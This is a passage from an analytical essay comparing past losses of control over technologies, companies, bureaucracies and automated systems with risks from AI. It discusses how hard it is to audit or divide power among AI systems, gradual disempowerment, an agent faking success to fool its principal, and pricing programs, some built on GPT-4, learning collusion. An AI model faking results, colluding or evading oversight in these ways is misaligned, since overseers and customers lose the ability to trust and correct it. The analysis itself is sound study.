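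The historians do show that people had chances to change course and sometimes took them. In 1926, for example, Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid at one standard frequency. People who believe the outcome is fixed are less likely to take such chances. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

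### Ozone, toads and penicillin

With snowmobiles and school tests, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. Three other cases leave less room for that.

A team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of gases, for refrigerators in 1928. Existing refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were barely toxic, didn't burn and reacted with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, they don't break down in the lower atmosphere and eventually reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, more than 40 years after CFCs went on sale. In 1985, British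 scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had gone.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required them only to halve production of CFCs, but by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop almost entirely by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost business to the others and protected very little ozone, so the members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

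They could do nothing about the gas already in the air. Without new emissions, the fraction left after t years is

$$\frac{N(t)}{N_0}=e^{-t/\tau}$$

where τ is the atmospheric lifetime, about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Fifty years after the last leak, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be there. The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. People lost control here through delayed knowledge, and then through damage that nobody can reverse in less than a lifetime.

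Cane toads spread because they multiply. In 1935 Queensland's sugar research bureau imported about a hundred of these large, poisonous toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of their young to eat the beetles damaging the cane. The plan had a respectable precedent, since a moth that Australian authorities released in the 1920s had cleared most of the country's prickly pear within a decade. But adult cane beetles feed high on the plant and their grubs live underground, so the toads ate other things. A retired entomologist, Walter Froggatt, had warned that they might become a pest. The federal government halted further releases for some months, then gave way to pressure from Queensland.

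A female cane toad can lay 10,000 eggs or more at a time. If one egg in 200 becomes an adult, each pair produces 50 adults. A campaign that kills 90 toads out of 100 then leaves five pairs, which can produce 250. The toads reached Western Australia in 2009. Their advance sped up from roughly 10 kilometres a year to more than 50, because the fastest toads arrive at the front together and breed with one another.

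Delayed knowledge of the danger can't explain the spread of antibiotic resistance, because Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He described a man who takes too little of the drug, breeds resistant bacteria in his throat and passes them to his wife, who dies. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. By 2019 resistant infections were directly causing about 1.27 million deaths a year.

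Antibiotic resistance spreads through natural selection, which favours the bacteria that survive each dose, but competition among users keeps it going. A patient gets the whole benefit of a course of antibiotics, while the small amount of resistance it adds affects everyone who will need the drug later. A farmer who stops adding antibiotics to feed may lose out to one who doesn't. People can reverse some of the damage if they act together. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, a feed additive that promotes resistance to an important hospital drug, and resistance in one group of chicken gut bacteria fell from about 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs, resistance hardly fell until farmers also cut back on a second drug, because the genes for resistance to the two drugs were on the same piece of DNA.

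### Who lost control, and of what

People can be said to have lost control in all three cases, but it is harder to say which people lost control of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. It distinguishes control by who holds it, which may be one person, an organisation or humanity, and by the level of the goals. These range from operational goals, such as making today's delivery, through tactical and strategic goals, to ideals. Someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another.

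On their account, staying in control takes four things. The first is the ability to set and revise goals. The second is a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The third is enough capacity to deal with whatever happens, and the fourth is a fit between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole. The table applies these conditions to the three cases.

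| | CFCs | Cane toads | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kept control | Manufacturers and households, over keeping things cold | Nobody, since the beetles survived too | Doctors, over most individual infections |
| Who lost it | Humanity, over its exposure to ultraviolet light | Australia, over its northern wildlife | Medicine as a whole, over whether its drugs go on working |
| What failed first | Sensing | Deciding, then the capacity to intervene | The fit between each user's goal and everyone's |
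| Main mechanism | Delayed knowledge and slow decay | Self-multiplication | Natural selection and competition among users |
| What people can still do | Wait decades for recovery | Protect particular places and species | Slow the loss and reverse some of it |

The definition fits the ozone case a little awkwardly. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would come about anyway, and give the sunrise as an example of something humanity doesn't control. By that standard, nobody controlled the ozone layer in 1920, because it needed no looking after. People had to start managing it because of CFCs.

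Their most useful point for the comparison with AI is that people can lose control without anything else gaining it. When people damaged the ozone layer, nothing else took control of it. The refrigerator makers of 1960 had excellent control over their own operations, and their success caused the harm.

### Inertia and opposition

People lose control to inertia when a process continues through persistence, numbers or sunk cost, and nothing responds to their attempt to stop it. They lose control to opposition when something changes its behavior to defeat that attempt. The test for strategic adaptation distinguishes the two. A CFC molecule fails this test because it lasts just as long whether or not anyone has signed a treaty.

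In the ozone case, the opposition came from people. Manufacturers lobbied against regulation for years. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were declaring almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found factories illegally using the gas to make insulating foam. Only measurements of the air exposed the factories, which weren't going to report themselves. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

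The difference affects how far a successful correction can be relied on. A measure that works against pure inertia keeps working, so scientists can estimate when the ozone layer will recover. Past success against an opponent is weaker evidence that a measure is working, because the opponent may have found a way around it or may be complying only where inspectors look. Natural selection falls in between, since it can make a drug as ineffective as any opponent could, but without foresight. Drug resistance therefore belongs with inertia, except that corrections to it lose their effect over time.

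In a modest sense, the sugar industry released something with goals of its own when it introduced cane toads. Toads look for food and shelter, and they hunted insects that nobody intended them to hunt. But they don't know that people are trying to get rid of them. Some animals can learn to get around human control, as when a horse learns to slip its halter, but the horse only gets free of the halter it is wearing.

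Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands. The effects of snowmobiles, CFCs and penicillin went well beyond anything that people chose, and in the case of penicillin they did so after a public warning. A version that fits the cases would be:

1. The effects of past technologies often escaped human decision, but no machine, chemical or drug worked out how to defeat people's attempts to correct it. Where something did, it was alive, and usually human.

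The new wording supports premise 3 less than the original did. History offers plenty of direct evidence about losing control to inertia, most of it discouraging, and that evidence doesn't depend on the technology having done only what people directed. The cases so far offer almost no evidence about opposition from the technology itself. Even the new wording may overstate how fully people controlled earlier technologies, because companies can pursue ends that none of their staff hold, and computer worms spread while people are trying to remove them.

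## Companies, bureaucracies and markets as partial agents

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by calling the state an "artificial man", with magistrates for joints and sovereignty for a soul. He later explained that a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise a representative, either one man or an assembly, and each member then counts as the author of whatever the representative does. If this is more than a figure of speech, people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries, and their success or failure in controlling states and companies is evidence about AI, not only about people.

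### Whether a group can be an agent

The philosopher Peter French thought that companies really act. As Fourie recounts, French pointed to a company's "internal decision structure", which is its organisation chart and its rules for what counts as a company decision. An engineer may recommend repairing a factory, the finance director may want to close it, and the board may vote to sell it. The structure combines their actions and intentions into a company decision.

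List argues from the practice of social scientists. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe a group is an agent if nobody can make sense of its behaviour without describing it as one, just as physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain falling objects without it. Many groups aren't agents, such as the pedestrians on a street. List says the same of workers on strike, because we can fully explain a strike in terms of the individual workers.

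A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that a group's opinion can't always be just the opinion of most of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a woman broke a contract. The law makes her liable if and only if she did a certain thing and had a contractual duty not to do it.

| | Did she do it? | Did she have a duty not to? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
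| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. If the court votes only on the last question, it clears her even though a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability. If it votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from the results, it finds her liable even though two of the three judges think she isn't. If there were a third condition, that the contract was valid, and each judge rejected a different one of the three, every condition would pass by two votes to one. A court that voted on the conditions would then find her liable even though no judge thought she was.

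List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting rule will sometimes give contradictory or incomplete answers if it must work for any consistent opinions the members might have, count all members equally and treat every question in the same way. To avoid this, a group has to break one of those conditions, for instance by letting its earlier decisions settle later ones. Under that approach, a board that has voted that a drug is safe, and then that the company will sell every safe drug it owns, is committed to selling this one even if most directors would now vote against it.

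Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie also describes, replied that actions always originate in a company's members. In his view, the company shapes its members' intentions and carries them out, but only conscious minds literally have beliefs and purposes, and a company has them only in an "as if" sense. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asked whether groups really exist and compared List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals come to coordinate their intentions.

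Velasquez is right that a company acts only when somebody in it does. But the court still reached a verdict that nobody could have predicted by asking each judge whether the woman was liable. Outsiders may likewise face a company position that none of its staff hold, though they can appeal to the staff directly. With an AI system, they may face the same problem without having anyone to appeal to.

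### Three kinds of organisation

Companies come closest to being full agents. They can find a new route when the old one fails, which is the mark of goal-directedness. Nokia began in 1865 as a Finnish pulp mill, and the group later made rubber boots, cables and mobile phones before it settled on network equipment. Companies also adapt strategically. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

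Companies can replicate themselves only partially, since people have to set up and run each subsidiary or franchise. They are also less autonomous than they look. No outsider approves most of what a company does, but its employees decide nearly all of it, except what the company has handed to software such as trading programs.

A bureaucracy, as the German sociologist Max Weber defined it, runs on written rules, fixed areas of responsibility, files and trained officials. Weber admired its precision, but he also saw that it would work for almost anyone who took control of it. An occupying army would need to replace only the senior officials. A bureaucracy can also keep applying rules when they no longer serve their purpose, which makes it less like a tool than Weber's account suggests. The American sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals in a 1940 essay. His example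 was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted the first flight over the South Pole for an American expedition. Officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence in the United States that the rules required.

The rule presumably existed to check that applicants had a real attachment to the country, and an agent pursuing that goal would have found Balchen an easy case. A rule-bound office is therefore only partly goal-directed, since it handles the cases its rules anticipate but keeps applying the same rules to cases they don't. Its officials may be much more flexible when protecting the office itself. Weber noted that officials keep their knowledge secret where they can, and that a minister facing them is an amateur facing experts.

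A market is different again, because no part of it represents a goal. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a tin mine fails, the price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Nobody plans this response, though it looks planned, and the market has no picture of the world that could be wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that markets contain no ethical prohibitions of their own and serve whoever can pay. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept exporting oats and cattle because the starving had no money to buy them.

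When governments ban a product, smugglers adapt with bribes and substitutes, which can make the market itself seem to fight back. The smugglers who survive are often just those whose method happened to work, as with bacteria exposed to antibiotics. A regulator who thinks of the market as an opponent will look for a leader to arrest, even though the price keeps the trade going.

### Companies as "slow AI"

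In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk given at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs that first appeared some time between 1553 and 1844. They pursue goals, and they can replace any employee, including a chief executive who damages the business. Some make cars or beer and others sell life insurance, but Stross thought they all share an implicit goal, revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or is taken over. They usually pursue revenue by selling their products, but sometimes they try to bring in money by changing their surroundings instead.

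Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) links Stross's view to that of another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang. Both thought that technology billionaires who feared runaway AI were projecting onto computers what they half knew about their own firms. The political theorist David Runciman took the comparison further in *The Handover* (2023). He treats modern states and companies as artificial agents that outlive and overpower the people in them, and thinks a great deal depends on how AI combines with these older agents. List counts group agents as a special case of AI whose "hardware" is social. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences too. He concludes that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the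 feedback that keeps them stable.

People who accept the analogy draw opposite conclusions from it. Chiang concluded that capitalism was the danger to worry about. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander agreed that companies and a future superintelligence would both be "non-human optimizers". He wrote that Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, yet the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he thought it absurd to dismiss the fear of AI because of this likeness. He compared it to arguing that there will be no fusion power plants because they would resemble stars.

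Alexander is right about the logic. The analogy shows that a system can contain full knowledge of what people value and still not serve those values. Whether AI will be as manageable as companies have been is a separate question that depends on what has kept companies manageable.

A company can do an enormous amount of work, but it can't react faster than the people in it. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares a company to a hard disk sent by post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments, which are slow themselves, can sometimes keep up with companies.

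Companies are also less clever than their size suggests. Miles simulated teams that adopt the best idea any member has, when the quality of ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. He reports that 100 people did about 25% better than one, and 1,000 people about 35% better. Those gains look too small, because the best of 100 independent ideas should average about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165. His point still holds, since the extra 900 people add only 15 points. Real teams do worse, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. When AlphaGo played the 37th move of a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, but it did much to win the game. A committee of Go players would have voted it down. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly argues that ten thousand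 average physicists probably could not have found general relativity.

A company also cannot copy its best people. A law firm that wants to double in size has to find and train hundreds of lawyers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years of training, while another copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it.

Each of those lawyers can also refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and this may be the most important difference. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But refusal is an unreliable safeguard. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any of his older men who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at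 first. So an organisation made of people can do terrible things, though its leaders can't be certain beforehand that everyone will go along.

### Controls that worked, and what they needed

The East India Company tested its makers' ability to control it. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade. Two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men, which nobody had intended in 1600. Parliament first gained real control over the company in 1773, after it had nearly gone bankrupt and needed a government loan. Parliament set up a board to supervise the company's political decisions in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped its trading altogether in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after the great rebellion of 1857. Members of Parliament held shares in the company for much of this time, which probably slowed the reforms.

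People did regain control of an artificial agent with its own army, but it took 85 years from the first serious attempt, and India suffered enormously. They got the chance to intervene because the company had run out of money.

| Control | A case where it worked | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | From 1793 Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for only 20 years at a time | A permission the organisation can't do without, and a date when it lapses |
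| Audit | University researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road and exposed the gap | Evidence the organisation doesn't control, and an auditor who understands it and doesn't depend on it |
| Separation of powers | In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes | Bodies with different interests, each strong enough to block another |
| Antitrust | In 1911 the same court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies | Parts that can work separately and that don't act as one afterwards |
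| Dissolution | Parliament wound up the East India Company in 1874 | Assets and staff within reach, and somebody to take over the work |

Some of these conditions are harder to meet with AI. An audit needs an auditor who can understand what the system is doing. Dividing power among three copies of the same model may achieve very little because the copies are likely to share the aim causing the trouble, whereas judges and presidents have different careers to protect. Closing a company works partly because its staff stop working for it, but an AI system might keep running.

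Liability is another control, and the law has often struggled to apply it to groups. List recalls the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank off Belgium in 1987, killing almost 200 people. The inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that matched the harm. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List proposes holding the company itself responsible, in criminal as well as civil law. For autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, he would require either that the system be able to act morally or that someone agree beforehand to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be able to act morally is too onerous and that regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. Fines deter a company because it needs money, but they would deter an AI system only if it, or someone able to restrain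 it, had something to lose.

### Hiring someone who knows more than you

Economists study this kind of problem with the principal-agent model. A principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort the principal can't see, so pay has to depend on results. Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if a manager works hard and 50% of the time if she doesn't, and that hard work costs her the equivalent of £30,000. The owner can't fine her for failure. If b is her bonus for success, in thousands of pounds, she will work hard only if

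$$0.8b-30\ \ge\ 0.5b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b\ge 100.$$

With a £100,000 bonus, the manager expects to receive £80,000 for work that costs her £30,000. Economists call the other £50,000 an agency rent, which she receives because the owner can't watch her. Better measurement lowers this rent. If an idle manager had only a 20% chance of being paid the bonus, £50,000 would be enough to motivate her and the rent would fall to £10,000.

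In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent research to argue against the worry that people would gradually lose control to AI systems working on their behalf. Agents often know more than the people who hire them, their principals, and he saw no sign in the research that the principals' losses become drastic as agents get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and concluded that it offered little evidence either way. It did suggest that AI agents might collect rents, but its models rarely included an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assumed that somebody would enforce the contract.

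Suppose the manager discovers a way to fake success that costs her £5,000 and fools the owner 90% of the time. For a bonus of b thousand pounds, faking is worth 0.9b − 5 to her and hard work is worth 0.8b − 30, so she will fake at any bonus, and a larger bonus makes faking even more attractive. With a bonus of £100,000, an audit would fix this if it caught at least 39% of the fakes that now get through. But the owner has to suspect that faking is possible before he pays for an audit, and he can't learn that from the model.

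Hanson's reassurance seems sound for an agent that is better at the job but has a known range of choices. A patient can't follow what a surgeon does but can see whether the operation worked, and can sue if it didn't. Hanson's reassurance is much less convincing for an agent that finds options faster than its principal can rule them out, or that can influence the court. Weber's officials already had some of this power over their ministers, though they still depended on their salaries.

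### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions both openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions need them to function. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they say that states' need for taxpayers, clerks and soldiers pushed them to educate their people and give them political rights. In the American economy, wages make up about 60% of national income and household spending about 70% of demand, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI systems did the work instead, these pressures would weaken, and so would votes and strikes, since a government or an employer could ignore them with fewer consequences.

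Companies may come to run without people gradually. Stross remarked that a firm keeps each employee only as long as the employee does the job more efficiently than software. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined automation reaching the companies themselves, and an economy that endlessly mines resources to make things that gain it more resources. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments toward automation, because those that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. Changes in one area, such as the economy, also affect others, such as government. For example, a company that has grown rich by automating can spend money to weaken the laws that would have slowed it down.

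Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens, can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less answerable to everyone else. Norway is an exception, but it was a settled democracy before it found its oil. This suggests existing institutions can survive the loss of a government's dependence on its citizens for decades at least, though Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff it.

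An institution's dependence on people also doesn't protect them by itself. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and did not serve their interests. People are protected when they can withhold something an institution needs, which takes a right to quit or the numbers to resist. The state's needs therefore probably explain less of the past than the theory implies, since people had to fight for much of what it attributes to those needs. The theory's warning about the future is more convincing, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs has no effect, whatever their legal rights.

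*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this theory and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while armies still needed soldiers and firms still needed customers who earned wages, people would keep much of their leverage.

The theory applies even if AI has no goals of its own. Software that does exactly what a ministry tells it would replace the clerk who might have refused, and obedient drones would replace the soldier. Companies and states have done harm but have generally come back under some control. That record is reassuring only as long as institutions need people, and perfectly obedient tools can end that need.

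## Automated systems that act before people can intervene

A machine with no aims of its own can still do great harm if it acts faster than people can stop it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned of this in *Science* in 1960. His paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared the people in charge of a fast machine to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

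Wiener thought that people need to be able to stop a machine and to find out in time that they should. A patient with ataxia may have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory set for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

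One of his examples was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote.

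Samuel was right about where a machine's purpose comes from, at least for the machines of his day and for the cases below. He also had good reason to reject Wiener's claim that the checkers program had partly escaped its maker's control, since he could still switch it off even when it beat him. But a machine without a will can still act on a subsidiary intention before its programmer sees it, and he may strongly object to that intention once he does.

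Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Several of the accidents described below fit that view fairly well.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate trading in shares and futures, published a joint report on this "Flash Crash" that September.

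At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the firm was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought much of what it sold. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the investment firm's program sell faster.

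A simplified model shows how this can get out of hand. Let S be the program's sales in a given minute and B the volume that has nothing to do with them, and suppose that each contract it sells leads to m trades in all, counting the resales. Then

$$S_{t+1}=0.09\,(B+mS_t)$$

Suppose B is 10,000 contracts a minute. If nobody resells anything, m is 1 and sales settle at about 990 a minute. If m is 8, they settle at about 3,200. Once m passes about 11, sales grow every minute without settling, even if the program follows its instructions perfectly.

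The last part of the fall was too fast for people to follow. Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, told a Senate committee that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, roughly the time a person needs to notice a change on a screen and press a key. An automatic rule then paused trading for five seconds. E-Mini prices steadied when trading resumed, but many individual shares kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from what the shares had been worth minutes earlier.

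The selling program can't fully explain the crash, because it sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, mostly while the market was recovering. In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with large sell orders that he meant to cancel, but he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall. The crash seems to have come from several programs, each doing roughly what its owner wanted, at a time when traders were already nervous.

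The clearest human decision was how to sell. The firm had previously used human judgement and several programs to make a sale of the same size, which took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The brokerage Knight Capital had much longer to react on 1 August 2012, and still lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

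The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, so orders carrying the flag started it again on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had later moved the part that counted the shares and, according to Feldman in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, had not retested the code.

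The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, the staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. This is very close to Wiener's ataxia, because the staff could switch things off but didn't know what the system was doing.

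### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Time pressure and bad information combined in the American army's Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. Its computers classify each object, and MIT Technology Review explains that operators see the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded signal, and friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

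During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three crew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also reports that a battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the war, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of all engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

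A person approved the shot at the Tornado. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer had classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The crew got no friendly reply to their identification signal, and their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

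In the F/A-18 case, people may not have realised they were giving an order to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the radar showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the crew complied.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust it. That made sense for a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. The board calculated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so that even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. For instance, if there were 2 million observations and each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending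 in a shootdown, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{2{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-2}\approx 86\%.$$

The calculation treats the observations as independent, but they weren't, because an aircraft with a broken transponder would fail to reply every time. The board also called the problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

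### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In the trading and missile cases, people wrote the rules the machines followed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested what happens when programs learn the rules themselves. They simulated two competing firms, each with a program that set its price. Each program could see both firms' previous prices and learned by trial and error which price earned the most profit over time. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

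Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the possible gain from not competing:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

Here π is the average profit per firm, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly. The programs typically scored between 70% and 90%. If each firm would earn £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly, a score of 80% means that the firms earned an average of £140 each.

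High prices alone might mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable, which is how human cartels discourage cheating.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that this result depends heavily on the programs' design, since programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned them set prices close to competitive levels. Calvano's programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which is too slow for most real markets. But Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents running on the language model GPT-4 reached high prices far more quickly, and that small changes in the wording of their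 instructions affected how high those prices were.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied places with only two competing stations and found that profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The rise took about a year to appear, as expected if the software had to learn. The evidence is only suggestive, because the economists inferred which stations used the software from how often and how quickly their prices changed.

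None of these programs had a goal of its own in the sense that matters for Harari's argument. The owners wanted profit and got it. Keeping prices high was what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, and the customers, rather than the owners, had reason to object to it.

### Waymo and the police cars

Waymo's driverless cars show how a machine can work around a barrier without a strategy for doing so. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, an article in Fortune that month, reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said nobody was hurt. Waymo continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

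The same article cites Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car that is very good at avoiding collisions can still be bad at recognizing why a police officer has parked across the road.

The car that tried to get past the patrol may only have been treating the police as an obstacle on the way to its destination, even though it looked like it was resisting authority. Blocking the same lanes with delivery vans would test this. If the car tried to get past the vans too, its behavior took goal-directedness but no strategic adaptation. The report contains no evidence of anything more than that.

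### What people delegated

| System | What people decided | What the machine decided | Properties present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program, 2010 | To sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume, whatever the price | When to sell, and how many contracts at a time | Full autonomy, partial goal-directedness |
| Knight's router | To let software send orders with no working limit | To keep sending orders for customers who already had their shares | Full autonomy |
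| Patriot | Where to put batteries, what counts as a missile, and when to use automatic mode | What each object was, and in automatic mode whether to fire | Partial autonomy, full in automatic mode; partial goal-directedness |
| Pricing programs | To maximise profit | Which price to charge, and how to answer a rival's cut | Full autonomy and goal-directedness, partial strategic adaptation |
| Waymo's cars | Where the cars may drive, and where each passenger is going | The route and each manoeuvre | Full autonomy and goal-directedness |

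None of these systems copies itself. Knight's router was not goal-directed, since it did the same thing whether or not it had filled the order, yet it lost more money than many deliberate frauds. Only the pricing programs clearly adapted to an opponent, which was a rival firm. They had no information about regulators and no way to respond to them.

The middle columns also show why "the machine decided" and "people were in control" are both misleading on their own. The army chose automatic mode, but nobody chose to shoot at Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18's pilot.

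### Halts, limits, overrides and boundaries

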